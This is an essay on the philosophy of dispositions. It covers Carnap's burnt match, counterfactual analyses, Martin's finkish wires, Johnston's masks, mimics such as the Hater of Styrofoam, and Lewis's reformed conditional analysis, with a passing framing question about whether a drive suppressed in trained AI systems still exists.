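# Masked and Finkish Dispositions, Normal Conditions, and Whether a Suppressed Drive Still Exists

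## What is a disposition, and why define it by what would happen?

A disposition is a property of being ready to respond in a certain way under a certain condition. The standard example is fragility. A fragile glass is ready to break if something strikes it. Similarly, soluble sugar is ready to dissolve in water, and an irascible man is ready to lose his temper if someone provokes him. A thing can have a disposition and never show it. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years and is then melted down was fragile the whole time, even though it never broke. According to Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998), the general mark of a disposition is that the behaviour associated with it need not occur.

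Dispositions are a little mysterious, because two things can differ in what they would do even if neither has ever done it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called them "ethereal". Philosophers accept this because they use the notion nearly everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that there are dispositional accounts of mental states, colours and values, and that Aristotle's *dunamis* and Locke's "power" are much the same idea.

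In difficult cases, a thing seems to have a disposition but would not respond even under the right condition, because something would interfere. People ask whether the disposition is still there in a well-wrapped glass, in a man who has learned to hold his temper, and, more recently, in AI systems trained to stop showing an unwanted drive. Any answer depends on what it is to have a disposition.

The *bearer* is the thing that has the disposition, here the glass. The *stimulus* is the condition that is supposed to bring the disposition out, here being struck. The *manifestation* is the response that shows it, here breaking. When a struck glass breaks, the blow is only part of the cause, since the same blow would have left a steel cup whole. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, uses *causal basis* for the property of the glass that joins with the blow to cause the breaking, presumably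 something about how its molecules hold together. Different fragile things may have different causal bases, and which properties can serve as one depends on the laws of nature.

D. M. Armstrong held that a thing's fragility is the same property as its causal basis. That makes it easy to see how fragility helps to cause a breaking, but it also means that fragility may be one property in a wine glass and another in a house of cards. E. W. Prior and her colleagues held instead that fragility is the property of having some suitable basis or other. Everything fragile shares that property, but it is hard to see what it adds if the basis already causes the breaking. Lewis leaned towards Prior's view but designed his own analysis to work with either. He asked what it takes for a thing to be disposed to break, and left open which of its properties the disposition is.

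An *intrinsic* property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself, so an exact duplicate would have it too, whatever its surroundings. An *extrinsic* property depends on something else. In Lewis's example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, and he is dangerous to bother only because he has a very big brother.

### Everyday words and explicit ones

Philosophers call a disposition *canonical* when its name mentions a stimulus and a manifestation, as "disposed to break when struck" does, and *conventional* when its name mentions neither, as with "fragile". Translating a conventional name into a canonical one is harder than it looks. Shattering and cracking presumably both show fragility, but it is less clear whether splintering, breaking cleanly in two, or the collapse of a house of cards does. Striking is a stimulus for fragility, but twisting and shaking seem to be as well.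 "Poisonous" also leaves out who would be poisoned. Someone who says that arsenic is poisonous usually means poisonous to humans, so the stimulus is a human swallowing it. In a conversation about dogs, the stimulus would be different.

Lewis took these problems in two steps. The first, which concerns the meaning of particular words, is to make the everyday word explicit by specifying the stimulus and the response. The second, which concerns dispositions as such, is to say what it means in general for a thing to be disposed to give that response to that stimulus. His example of a lethal virus shows how much the first step can involve. In his slightly simplified account, HIV does not itself interfere with any process that constitutes life. It disables the victim's defences, and other pathogens do the killing. People still call it lethal, so the response that goes with "lethal virus" must be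 death by any route. Separating the two steps is sensible, but it gives defenders of a general analysis a convenient reply whenever the analysis gives the wrong verdict on a fragile glass, because they can say that someone specified the stimulus badly.

Some dispositions have no single stimulus and response. Gilbert Ryle made this point in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A hard object resists deformation, but it also gives out a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who runs into it, and makes a ball bounce. Ryle distinguished such dispositions from "single-track" ones like brittleness, and thought that most of the interesting dispositions of people have many tracks. A skater may keep insisting that the ice will bear his weight, but if he stays at the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle, he has his doubts. Desires and character traits also show up in many kinds of response,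 so a test that looks at only one kind will miss most of them. The literature on defining dispositions still uses mostly single-track examples because they are simpler.

### Carnap's burnt match

The second step, the general analysis, first became pressing for early twentieth-century empiricists. They wanted a scientific language in which they could spell out every meaningful sentence in terms of observation and elementary logic, but nobody observes the solubility of a dry lump of sugar. Rudolf Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, began with the natural suggestion that a thing is soluble in water if and only if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water.

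The definition fails because Carnap treated the "if" implied by "whenever" as a material conditional. A material conditional, "if A, then B", is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is automatically true when A is false. Carnap's example was a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before. Nobody ever put it in water, and now nobody can, so "If the match is in water at time *t*, it dissolves at *t*" is true for every *t*. The proposed definition therefore implies that the match was soluble, although wooden matches are not.

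Carnap's way out was to put the test at the front. With $W(x,t)$ for "*x* is put into water at *t*", $D(x,t)$ for "*x* dissolves at *t*" and $S(x)$ for "*x* is soluble", his *reduction sentence* is:

$$\forall x\,\forall t\,[\,W(x,t) \supset (S(x) \equiv D(x,t))\,]$$

Carnap's sentence means that if a thing is put into water at some time, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves at that time. This settles whether anything that has been in water is soluble. But the burnt match was never put into water, so the sentence is true of it whether or not we count the match as soluble. Carnap therefore avoided the wrong answer about the match, but left open whether it is soluble.

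He accepted this. He described such a sentence as a kind of "conditioned definition" and acknowledged that in general one cannot translate a term introduced this way back into the older vocabulary. He also allowed several reduction sentences for one term. A physicist can measure the strength of an electric current by the heat it produces, the deflection of a magnetic needle or the silver it deposits, and each method can have its own sentence. Several sentences cover more cases, but they still leave undecided whether the term applies to a thing that has undergone none of the tests. This gap is especially serious for a theory of dispositions, because people want the concept precisely for cases like the glass that nobody ever strikes.

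### From "if it does" to "if it did"

After further attempts, most philosophers concluded that no definition in Carnap's style of logic would work, and they turned to a different kind of "if", which Ryle had already used. He wrote that for glass to be brittle means that it would fly into fragments if anything struck or strained it, which can be true even if nothing ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ryle, Goodman and W. V. Quine as the explicit defenders of this view, with "countless others" holding it implicitly. Ryle's version was looser than the formula later writers took from it. He said that brittle things are "bound or likely" to break, and that a habitual smoker is prone to smoke except when he is eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending a funeral, or has just put his pipe down.

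Goodman was warier. In *Counterfactuals and Dispositions* he granted that claims about dispositions are easy to put into the "would" form, but added that few people were still willing to treat such a conditional as an explanation that needs no further analysis. One problem is deciding which facts to hold fixed. If someone had struck a dry match in an ordinary room, it would have lit, but only given oxygen, little wind, enough friction and other conditions, with no obvious end to the list. We can't hold all the facts fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light. We want to keep only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but this relies on the same "would" that we are trying to explain.

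### Nearest situations

Philosophers call conditionals of this kind *counterfactuals*. The name is slightly misleading, since the "if" part can be true: a doctor may say that if Jones had swallowed arsenic he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now, and mean it as evidence that he did. The most popular account of them took shape around 1970, chiefly in the work of Robert Stalnaker and of Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets it out in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Some are closer to the actual world than others, in the sense of being more like it. Writing $A > C$ for "if *A* were the case, *C* would be the case", the account is:

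$A > C$ is true if and only if *C* holds in all the closest situations in which *A* holds.

To judge what would happen if a glass fell, we consider the situations most like the actual one except that the glass falls. Situations in which bubble wrap materialises around it in mid-air are possible, but they are too different from the actual one to count. This assumes that some situations are the most similar to the actual one. Lewis had a more general version for cases where, however similar a situation is, another is more similar still.

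How similar an imagined situation must be to the actual one depends partly on the conversation. Quine's example was Caesar in command in the Korean War. If the topic is Caesar's ruthlessness, he would have used the atom bomb, but if the topic is his choice of weapons, he would have used catapults. Critics regard this dependence on context as a weakness of counterfactuals, and a definition of dispositions that relies on them has the same weakness.

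One feature of the account matters a great deal for what philosophers later did with dispositions. Imagine a house with a drawer of silver and a dog that sleeps lightly. Both of these can be true:

- If a burglar came in tonight, the dog would not stay asleep.
- If a burglar came in tonight and the dog stayed asleep, the silver would be gone by morning.

The first sentence is true because in the nearest situations where a burglar comes, the dog behaves as usual and wakes. The second depends on more distant situations, the nearest ones where a burglar comes and the dog sleeps through it, and in those the silver is lost. If *p* is the burglar's coming, *q* the dog's staying asleep and *r* the loss of the silver, the two sentences have the form "if *p*, not *q*" and "if *p* and *q*, then *r*". The second sentence is not trivially true, since "if a burglar came in and the dog stayed asleep, the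 silver would be safe" is false. According to Lewis, supposing *p* and *q* together is more far-fetched than supposing *p* alone, but it is still allowed. So it makes sense to ask what would happen if a stimulus came and the thing kept some state, even when the stimulus would in fact have removed that state.

This is harder to explain on a rival account, the *strict* view, which holds that a counterfactual is true only if *C* holds in every relevant situation where *A* holds, near or far. If none of the relevant burglar situations contains a sleeping dog, the second sentence is true only because there are no cases that could make it false. Recent defenders reply that people widen the range of situations they have in mind when they hear the second sentence. As evidence, they can point out that order matters. "If I were an Olympic athlete I would win, but if I were one with a broken leg I would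 lose" sounds fine, but the same two claims in reverse order sound like a contradiction. The dispute is unresolved, but it makes little difference here, because on either account each sentence about the dog is true when someone says them in the order above.

### The simple conditional analysis

With the "would" conditional in hand, the definition is short. In Lewis's formulation:

Something *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* would give *r* if it were to undergo *s* at *t*.

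This is the *simple conditional analysis*. If $S(x,t)$ now stands for "*x* undergoes *s* at *t*" and $R(x)$ for "*x* gives response *r*", then saying that *x* is disposed at *t* to give *r* in response to *s* means that $S(x,t) > R(x)$. The analysis includes a time because things can gain and lose dispositions. A glassblower anneals a new joint to make it less fragile, and peace and quiet can soothe an irascible man.

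People liked this definition partly because it gives the right answer about Carnap's match. In the nearest situations in which someone drops the match in water before it burns, it gets wet but doesn't dissolve, so it was not soluble. By the same reasoning, a lump of sugar that never gets wet is soluble. The difference between an untouched glass and an untouched steel cup is also no longer mysterious, because it is a difference in which conditionals are true of them. The same formula works for glasses, sugar and tempers. Even Lewis, who rejected it as a definition, kept it as a rule of thumb, since most fragile things would break if struck.

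The simple conditional analysis also ties dispositions closely to tests. If someone strikes a thing at *t* and it does not break, the conditional is false of it at *t*, so the thing was not disposed at that moment to break when struck. On this analysis, a disposition could never be present and fail to show itself when the stimulus comes. A suppressed drive that would not appear when prompted would therefore not exist. Lewis called the analysis "Simple indeed – but false", because C. B. Martin had found counterexamples to it.

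## How do finks, masks and mimics break the simple definition?

The simple conditional analysis says that a thing has a disposition if and only if it would respond to the stimulus. Philosophers have found many counterexamples to both halves of this claim. Some things have the disposition but would not respond, which contradicts the "only if" half, and others would respond but lack the disposition, which contradicts the "if" half.

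### The electro-fink

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexamples in "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994), although other philosophers had already been repeating them for decades. They concern an electrical wire, which counts as *live* if and only if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this definition as artificial, but it supplies a definite stimulus and manifestation.

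Suppose that the wire is dead and that someone connects it to an *electro-fink*, a machine that detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. If a conductor touched the wire, current would flow, so the simple conditional analysis implies that the wire is live now. But the wire is dead until a conductor touches it, which refutes the "if" half of the analysis. In Lewis's terms, the wire has a *finkish lack*, meaning that it lacks a disposition that the stimulus would cause it to gain.

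Martin's machine also runs on a reverse cycle, in which the wire is live and the machine makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. No current would flow on contact, so the analysis implies that the wire is not live, although it is. This refutes the "only if" half of the analysis. Lewis called the wire's disposition *finkish* because it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. Hájek points out in *Minkish dispositions* that some writers call this case a "reverse fink", while for Lewis it is the standard case of a finkish disposition.

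The wire is a slightly awkward example, because whether a wire is live depends partly on its power supply. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) retells the story with a machine that kills the wire by cutting its connection to the generator, which looks more like a change in the wire's surroundings than in the wire. Lewis's own example in *Finkish Dispositions* avoids this problem. A sorcerer is fond of a certain glass, which is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line. He does nothing to it, but if anyone struck it, he would instantly cast a spell that made it sturdy, so it would not break. The glass differs from its plainly fragile duplicates only in that a sorcerer is watching it. If dispositions are intrinsic, then the sorcerer's glass is fragile too. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, and a few philosophers, Hájek among them, deny that the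 glass is disposed to break when struck.

Something close to a finkish disposition exists without any magic. In *How to Speak of the Colors*, Johnston asks whether being green could simply be a disposition to look green. He imagines a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but blushes bright red whenever anyone is about to see it. It is green, but it would not look green if someone viewed it. He compares it with rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment in the rods of the human eye. Rhodopsin is crimson in near darkness, but good light bleaches it, first to yellow and then to transparent. People know that it is crimson because they can view it in light too dim to start the reaction, so a weak stimulus reveals a property that the full stimulus would destroy.

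### The objection about timing

A defender of the simple analysis can object that a fink must act either too late or impossibly fast. If the reverse-cycle machine acts slightly after contact, the conductor briefly touches a live wire, so current should flow and the conditional is true after all. If the machine acts at the instant of contact, cause and effect are simultaneous, which is not how the world normally works, and the defender can fairly say that intuitions about such a case are worth little.

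Lewis thought that a defender of the simple definition could answer cases in which the fink acts before the stimulus. Johnston's chameleon anticipates its observer, and in another of his examples an angel makes a cup shatterproof once it starts to fall. When we suppose that a hammer hits the cup at noon, we usually keep the history before noon as it actually was. Nobody was swinging a hammer then, so nothing alerted the angel, and at noon the cup is still fragile and breaks. To include the angel's warning, we would have to reason backwards from the blow to whatever must have led up to it. Philosophers call this *backtracking*, and the defender can insist that the conditionals that define dispositions do not backtrack.

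Lewis replied that the disposition is still there when the stimulus arrives, but that many responses take time. Charge has to build up, tiny cracks have to spread, or a man's vexation has to mount until he loses his temper. If the disposition disappears part-way through, the response never comes. The machine therefore only has to be quick, and on its reverse cycle it can simply be a sensitive circuit-breaker. Lewis also changed the response in the example from any flow of current to a flow of a certain wattage for a certain time, say enough to electrocute someone. A little current passes before the breaker trips, so the wire's disposition to electrocute is finkish, but its disposition to start conducting is not.

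This answer is convincing, since circuit-breakers exist and people have clear intuitions about them, but it only works for responses that take time. Bird argued that finks are impossible for fundamental dispositions, meaning those with no causal basis; charge may be one. If such a disposition had to last for a certain period before the response came, something would have to mark how much of the period had passed. In a glass the spreading cracks do this, but a fundamental disposition has no inner workings that could change. Bird concluded that its response comes either instantly or, if time passes in discrete steps, at the next step, so a fink has no time to act. Glasses and tempers do have inner workings, so this argument does not protect the simple analysis from ordinary finks.

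### Masks and antidotes

Johnston's other counterexample to the "only if" half does not depend on timing. A packing company discovers that a glass cup breaks in three stages: a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many bonds break and the cup shatters. The company makes a support that fits inside the cup and stops it from deforming. If someone struck the packed cup, it would not break. But Johnston held that it is still fragile, and people who pack glasses presumably agree, since they pack them because they are fragile. He called this *masking*, and defined a mask as something outside the bearer that causes an outcome incompatible with the manifestation.

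In Bird's version, a fatal poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but someone who has also taken an antidote can survive. An antidote can work by changing the body so that the poison no longer has its usual effect, while the poison and the causal basis of its disposition to kill stay the same. Bird extended the word "antidote" to anything that interferes with the conditions a disposition normally needs. Schrenk, in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, describes another of Bird's examples, a pile of uranium above its critical mass. The pile is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction, but if its radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism pushes in boron rods that absorb the radiation. Like a fink, the rods move only once the stimulus is present, but they don't change the uranium.

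"Mask" and "antidote" are for most purposes two names for the same thing. Johnston's definition emphasizes what the interfering thing brings about, while Bird's emphasizes what it takes away. Both definitions fit the packed cup and the poison, but they may not both apply when a normal condition is missing. A match struck in a vacuum lacks the oxygen it needs, which fits Bird's description well, but it is less clear that anything is causing the match to stay unlit.

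Bird also explained how finks and antidotes are related. A disposition's causal basis produces the response together with further conditions, usually in the environment. A fink removes the causal basis, while an antidote removes the further conditions. His example of an irascible man shows that it can be hard to tell by watching which has happened. The man thinks anger is a sin and wants to avoid showing it. If he takes a fast-acting drug at the first provocation and it makes him placid, the drug changes the brain state that made him irascible, so his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue instead, he remains irascible, and Bird thought we might call this an antidote.

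The classification can also depend on whose disposition is in question. Martin stressed that dispositions often come in pairs. For example, a coloured disc is disposed to cause a sensation of yellow in a viewer, and the viewer is disposed to have one. Saul Kripke imagined a shade called "killer yellow" that instantly kills anyone who sees it. On Lewis's account, the viewer's disposition is finkish, since seeing the disc destroys it, but the disc's disposition is not. The disc causes no sensation because no viewer survives long enough to have one. Similarly, Bird's antidote seems to mask the poison's disposition to kill by removing the body's disposition to die of the poison.

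As with the sorcerer's glass, the main argument that the packed cup is still fragile is that an identical cup without packing is fragile, and packing a cup does not alter the glass. *Improving Bird's antidotes* (2003) makes explicit that Bird's cases refute the conditional analysis only if we also assume that dispositions are intrinsic. Even so, masks are harder to dismiss than finks because they are so common. People often wrap valuable glasses, and the simple analysis implies that a well-wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck.

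### The Hater of Styrofoam

In the remaining kind of counterexample, the response comes from the wrong source, called a *mimic*. Lewis's example, which he took "near enough" from Daniel Nolan, is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam loathes that sound and tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. When he is within earshot, the dish would break if struck, although nobody would call styrofoam fragile. In Johnston's example, an angel finds a gold chalice so garish that he has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. In both cases the conditional is true but the disposition is absent, which refutes the "if" half of the definition.

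Lewis did not think the Hater example showed anything about dispositions in general. He was willing to say that, near the Hater, styrofoam dishes are disposed to end up broken if struck. But they lack a disposition to break by the direct and standard process by which fragile things usually break, and he thought the meaning of "fragile" includes that process. This explains why people refuse to call the dish fragile, but it also means the plain conditional "it would break if struck" was never enough for fragility.

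In some related cases the simple analysis gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Johnston imagined a fragile cup and a deranged guardian angel who has decided to break it when someone strikes it, by means unrelated to its fragility. Lewis imagined a glass that has one causal basis for fragility and would swap it for a different one if struck. Both the cup and the glass are fragile and would break if struck, but neither breaking would show the fragility that the thing has now. So a thing can have a disposition and give the right response without that response being a manifestation of the disposition.

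The main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Is the disposition present? | Is the conditional true? | What happens to the causal basis? | Is the interference at the basis or at the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fink: live wire with a circuit-breaker | Yes | No | The stimulus leads to its removal | Basis |
| Finkish lack: dead wire with an electro-fink | No | Yes | It is absent until the stimulus brings it about | Basis |
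| Mask: packed cup, or poison with an antidote | Yes | No | It stays in place | Effect |
| Mimic: styrofoam dish near the Hater | No | Yes | It is absent throughout | Effect |

### The conditional fallacy

Both cycles of the electro-fink are examples of what Shope (1978) had already called the *conditional fallacy*. Philosophers commit it when they define something by what would happen if some event occurred, but overlook that the event could itself create or remove the thing they are defining. Suppose someone defines a quiet classroom as one in which an inspector would hear nothing if she opened the door. If the pupils are shouting but fall silent whenever the door opens, the classroom is quiet by this definition even while they shout.

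Girard and Moretti, in *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, set the mistake out as a pair of arguments. Let *p* be the claim that the thing has the disposition, *q* the claim that the stimulus occurs and *r* the claim that the response occurs. The box means "necessarily", since a definition is supposed to hold in every possible situation. For a finkish lack, the argument is:

$$\Box\,(p \equiv (q > r)),\quad q > p \quad\therefore\quad p$$

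In the nearest situations where a conductor touches the dead wire, the electro-fink has made the wire live, which is the second premise. The definition holds in those situations too, so the wire would conduct there if touched. Since a conductor is touching it there, it does conduct. The actual wire would therefore conduct if touched, so by the definition it is already live, but in fact it is dead. Since the reasoning is valid and the machine is possible, the definition must be false.

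For a finkish disposition the argument runs the other way:

$$\Box\,(p \equiv (q > r)),\quad q > \neg p \quad\therefore\quad \neg p$$

This would prove that Johnston's green chameleon is not green, on the grounds that it would not be green if anyone looked. The same pattern appears in theories of truth. Some philosophers hold that a statement is true if and only if people would rationally believe it under ideal conditions for inquiry. The statement "Conditions for inquiry are ideal" would be true under those conditions, and a parallel argument seems to show that it is already true, which it plainly is not. Girard and Moretti reply that this argument needs controversial assumptions about which situations count as nearest.

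With masks and mimics, unlike finks, the stimulus does not change whether the disposition is there. The packed cup would still be fragile if someone struck it, and the styrofoam dish would still not be. Masks therefore cause trouble for more than counterfactual definitions. Finks do little harm to Carnap's reduction sentence, which covers only things that someone actually tests, because once the machine has acted, a wire is live if and only if it conducts. But if someone strikes the packed cup and it does not break, the sentence wrongly implies that the cup is not fragile.

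### Losing the basis and blocking the effect

A fink has to depend on the stimulus. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives the example of a person who is ready to douse a flammable object with water before it can catch fire. The object is flammable as long as the water stays in the bucket. If he had soaked it the day before, there would be no fink and no puzzle, because the object would not have been flammable while it was wet. A mask can be in place for years before any stimulus comes, and it is a mask even if none ever does. *On Dispositional Masks* uses the example of a glass in bubble wrap that nobody ever drops. The wrap still masks the glass's fragility, so a record of what has happened to a thing cannot show whether something is masking one of its dispositions.

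Finks and masks also differ in how they leave the object after a test. Once a fink has acted, the disposition is gone, at least for a while, so striking the sorcerer's glass again would only show that it is now sturdy. A packed cup is still as fragile as before, or nearly so, after someone strikes it, and anyone can take the packing out and break it.

Finks, masks and mimics need different repairs to the definition. The obvious repair for finks, which Lewis developed, is to ask what would happen if the stimulus came and the causal basis stayed in place. A wire that stayed live for long enough would electrocute someone who touched it, even though the circuit-breaker would in fact cut the power first. This repair doesn't help with masks, because the packed cup keeps its causal basis anyway. A repair for masks has to address what lies between the basis and the response, and a repair for mimics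 has to specify how the response must come about.

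## Does Lewis's appeal to an underlying cause repair it?

Martin responded to his own counterexamples by giving up on defining dispositions. He held that every property has a dispositional side that nothing more basic explains, and that philosophers should use it to explain causes and laws, not the reverse. Lewis thought this was an overreaction. The simple conditional analysis was wrong about finks, but he took that as a reason to look for a slightly less simple one, using ideas about properties, causes and counterfactuals that many philosophers already shared. He set out the result, the *reformed conditional analysis*, in *Finkish Dispositions*.

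### Building the definition

Lewis began from the idea that a thing is fragile if and only if it has a causal basis for fragility. The sorcerer's glass has such a basis, although it would lose that basis if struck, so it is fragile. A sturdy glass that a sorcerer would weaken on impact does not have one yet, so it is not fragile. Both answers are right, but Lewis still had to say what makes a property a causal basis. He did so with a conditional, adding a clause each time he found a case that it wrongly admitted.

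The definition first requires the thing to have some intrinsic property *B* at the time in question. *B* can be an absence, such as a lack of fear, because absences affect what happens. But it can't be extrinsic, or else having a very big brother could be the basis of one of Willie's own dispositions.

We then suppose that the stimulus comes and that the thing keeps *B* for as long as it takes to produce the response. This correctly counts the sorcerer's glass as fragile, because it would break if someone struck it and it kept its weak bonds. Lewis set no fixed length of time. A glass needs a fraction of a second, while a slow poison might need days.

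Supposing that the glass keeps one particular property when a hammer hits it avoids two problems. Lewis pointed out that supposing nothing intrinsic to the glass changes would hold too much fixed, because a glass that does not bend, compress or vibrate does not break either. Martin had warned that supposing the glass keeps its dispositions would make the definition circular, because it would use the notion of a disposition to say what a disposition is.

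As it stands, though, the definition lets in properties that have nothing to do with breaking. Suppose the sturdy glass is blue, and the sorcerer would make it fragile if anyone struck it. If someone struck it and it stayed blue, it would break, so being blue would count as a basis for fragility. Lewis also considered the property of either not being struck or breaking. Any glass that isn't being struck has this property, however sturdy it is. If someone struck the glass and it still had the property, it would have to be breaking. To exclude both cases, Lewis required that the stimulus and the thing's having the property would jointly *cause* the response. Being blue would not cause the breaking, and the second property guarantees it only as a matter of logic.

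Requiring an underlying cause still fails to exclude one kind of finkish lack, which Lewis credited Martin with pointing out. Suppose a glass needs two properties, *B* and *B′*, to break when struck, but has only *B*. It is not fragile. But if the blow itself would give it *B′*, the glass would break, and *B* would be one of the causes. Lewis therefore required an *x-complete* cause, which includes every intrinsic property of the thing *x* that contributes to the response but may leave out things outside *x*. The blow and *B* are not an *x*-complete cause of the breaking, because they leave out *B′*.

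The whole definition, slightly reworded, is:

Something *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has at *t* some intrinsic property *B* such that, for some later time *t′*, if *x* were to undergo *s* at *t* and keep *B* until *t′*, then *s* and *x*'s having *B* would together be an *x*-complete cause of *x*'s giving *r*.

Let $S(x,t)$ mean, as before, that *x* undergoes *s* at *t*. Let $K(x,B,t')$ mean that *x* keeps *B* until *t′*, and let $C(x,B)$ mean that *s* and *x*'s having *B* are an *x*-complete cause of the response. The right-hand side is then:

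$$\exists B\,\exists t'\,\big[\,B(x,t)\wedge\big((S(x,t)\wedge K(x,B,t')) > C(x,B)\big)\big]$$

where *B* ranges over intrinsic properties. Lewis called it "an unlovely mouthful", but he hoped that it would do the job.

### The electro-fink again

For Martin's wires, let *B* be whatever electrical state of the wire itself distinguishes a live wire from a dead one. On Lewis's analysis, the wire with a circuit-breaker is live, as it should be, because contact and *B* would together electrocute someone if the wire kept *B* for long enough.

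The dead wire attached to an electro-fink would enter the same state on contact, but it is not in that state now, so the state cannot be *B*. The wire has other properties that would help cause a current, such as being made of copper. But being made of copper is not an *x*-complete cause on its own, because it leaves out the electrical state that the machine would add. The definition therefore correctly implies that the wire is dead.

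The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of the definition that omits this last clause. It requires only that the stimulus and *B* jointly cause the response, and suggests that the live wire's *B* might be its having free electrons. But a dead copper wire also has free electrons, and they would carry the current once the machine had acted. The dead wire therefore seems to qualify as live under the simplified version.

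### Are exact duplicates disposed alike?

Lewis required *B* to be intrinsic because he accepted the more general premise that exact intrinsic duplicates subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The laws must be the same because, under different laws, a duplicate of a fragile glass might bend slightly when struck and then regain its shape.

Lewis used the premise against a subtle defence of the simple analysis. The defender says that a finkishly fragile thing has a compound disposition. It is in a state that resembles fragility, but it is also disposed to lose that state when struck, and we go wrong if we consider the state on its own. Lewis doubted this, but the sorcerer's glass let him avoid the argument. The premise implies that the glass is fragile, like its duplicates, and that it has no disposition to lose its fragility if struck, because the duplicates have none.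 The protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer. Lewis admitted that the simple analysis and the premise are both attractive, but the example forces a choice between them, and he found the premise more attractive.

Lewis gives the example of Willie for readers who distrust examples about sorcerers. Anyone who bothers Willie will come to grief because of his brother, but Lewis thought it plainly wrong to attribute this to a disposition of Willie's. The disposition is the brother's, because its causal basis is intrinsic to the brother. Lewis accepted that his view could lead to surprises in physics, and he preferred that risk to attributing the disposition to Willie. For example, if an electron's negative charge turned out to involve the state of a surrounding aether, electrons would not be disposed to repel one another.

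Other ordinary examples suggest that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on things outside the object. Sydney Shoemaker observed that his key was disposed to open his front door, but would lose this disposition if someone changed the lock, even though the key itself stayed the same. One reply is that the key's only real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that it would keep this disposition. Jennifer McKitrick argued that this reply fails, and gave further examples of extrinsic dispositions, including weight, visibility and vulnerability. A soldier in an open field is vulnerable to snipers, while an exact duplicate of him in a bunker is not.

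Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, objects to both McKitrick's definition of an extrinsic disposition and her examples. He argues partly that, intuitively, an object would have its disposition even if nothing else existed. This is plausible for a glass but much less so for the key, since it is hard to see how a key could be disposed to open a particular door in a universe without doors.

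McKitrick's examples seem good enough to refute the premise in its general form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia also concludes that it is false. The Encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Sungho Choi that, without this premise, Lewis loses the support he offered for Martin's counterexamples. This seems too strong, because the sorcerer example needs only the narrower claim that *fragility* is intrinsic. Someone can accept the examples of the key and the soldier without thinking that two identical glasses might differ in fragility.

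Lewis's reformed analysis handles McKitrick's examples better than his premise that duplicates are disposed alike. The key's shape is an intrinsic property that, together with a turn in the lock, would open the door. If someone changed the lock, the key would keep its shape, but the shape would no longer have that effect. The analysis therefore implies that the key would lose its disposition to open the door. Lewis made *B* intrinsic to protect his premise, but that is not enough, because what *B* would cause also depends on its surroundings.

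Someone might go further and let *B* be extrinsic. Hauska noted that this might give things dispositions that nobody would ordinarily ascribe to them, as with Willie (*In defence of causal bases*, 2008). One could insist that these dispositions exist but are "bizarre and useless", or restrict which extrinsic properties or stimuli count.

Hauska's main concern was whether every disposition has a causal basis. Lewis assumed so, following Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson. They imagined someone knocking an object in a world where earlier events settle everything that happens. If the object won't break, they argued, it isn't fragile. If it will, something about it must be enough, together with the knock, to cause the breaking, and that is the basis. Lewis noticed that the first step relies on the simple analysis, but he thought the flaw was minor because the simple analysis still works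 as a rule of thumb.

The harder cases are fundamental properties such as charge. Electrons appear to have no parts, so nothing like the bonds in a glass could underlie an electron's disposition to repel other electrons. Neil Williams replied that a particle without parts may still have further properties, and that physicists describe particles by their dispositions because they can study particles only by bombarding them and watching how they react. Hauska argued that all dispositions have bases, and that the reformed analysis can use them without difficulty. The dispute may matter little for finks, though. Busck Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, suggested that the examples of finks may be persuasive only because we imagine a basis changing. If so, finks may pose no problem for the simple analysis of dispositions that have no basis.

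### Masks and "book-keeping"

Masks are a much more serious problem for Lewis than baseless dispositions. Johnston's cup keeps its causal basis when packed, so the reformed analysis, like the simple one, implies that the packed cup is not disposed to break when struck.

Mimics also satisfy Lewis's analysis. The styrofoam dish has a microstructure that makes its distinctive sound, and it would keep that structure while the sound brought the Hater to tear it apart. The structure would then be part of the cause of the breaking, so the dish counts as disposed to break. Even Willie may satisfy the analysis. If his brother comes because he hears Willie shout, then Willie's loud voice is an intrinsic property that would help cause harm to his tormentors.

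Lewis discussed masks only briefly, using the example of poison. He preferred to correct the stimulus by saying that a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it *without its antidote*. Johnston would keep the simpler stimulus, swallowing, and say that the antidote masks the disposition. Lewis suspected that there was no real disagreement, "only a difference between styles of book-keeping". If so, he thought his own style was at least as good. People who talk about masks will presumably agree that the poison is also disposed to kill when someone takes it without the antidote, so they need two dispositions and Lewis needs only one.

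This is convincing about the word "poison", since both sides agree about who would die and when, and everyday words rarely specify a stimulus exactly. But Lewis's definition is supposed to cover any stimulus, including simply being struck. The packed cup and an exact duplicate standing unpacked on a table are both disposed to break when struck without packing, which fits Lewis's premise about duplicates. Under his definition, however, the unpacked cup is disposed to break when struck and the packed cup is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia holds that Lewis's treatment of masks is "on a collision course" with his premise, and this seems right. The conflict follows from the definition, as the verdicts about the key do, so it does not depend on his remark about book-keeping.

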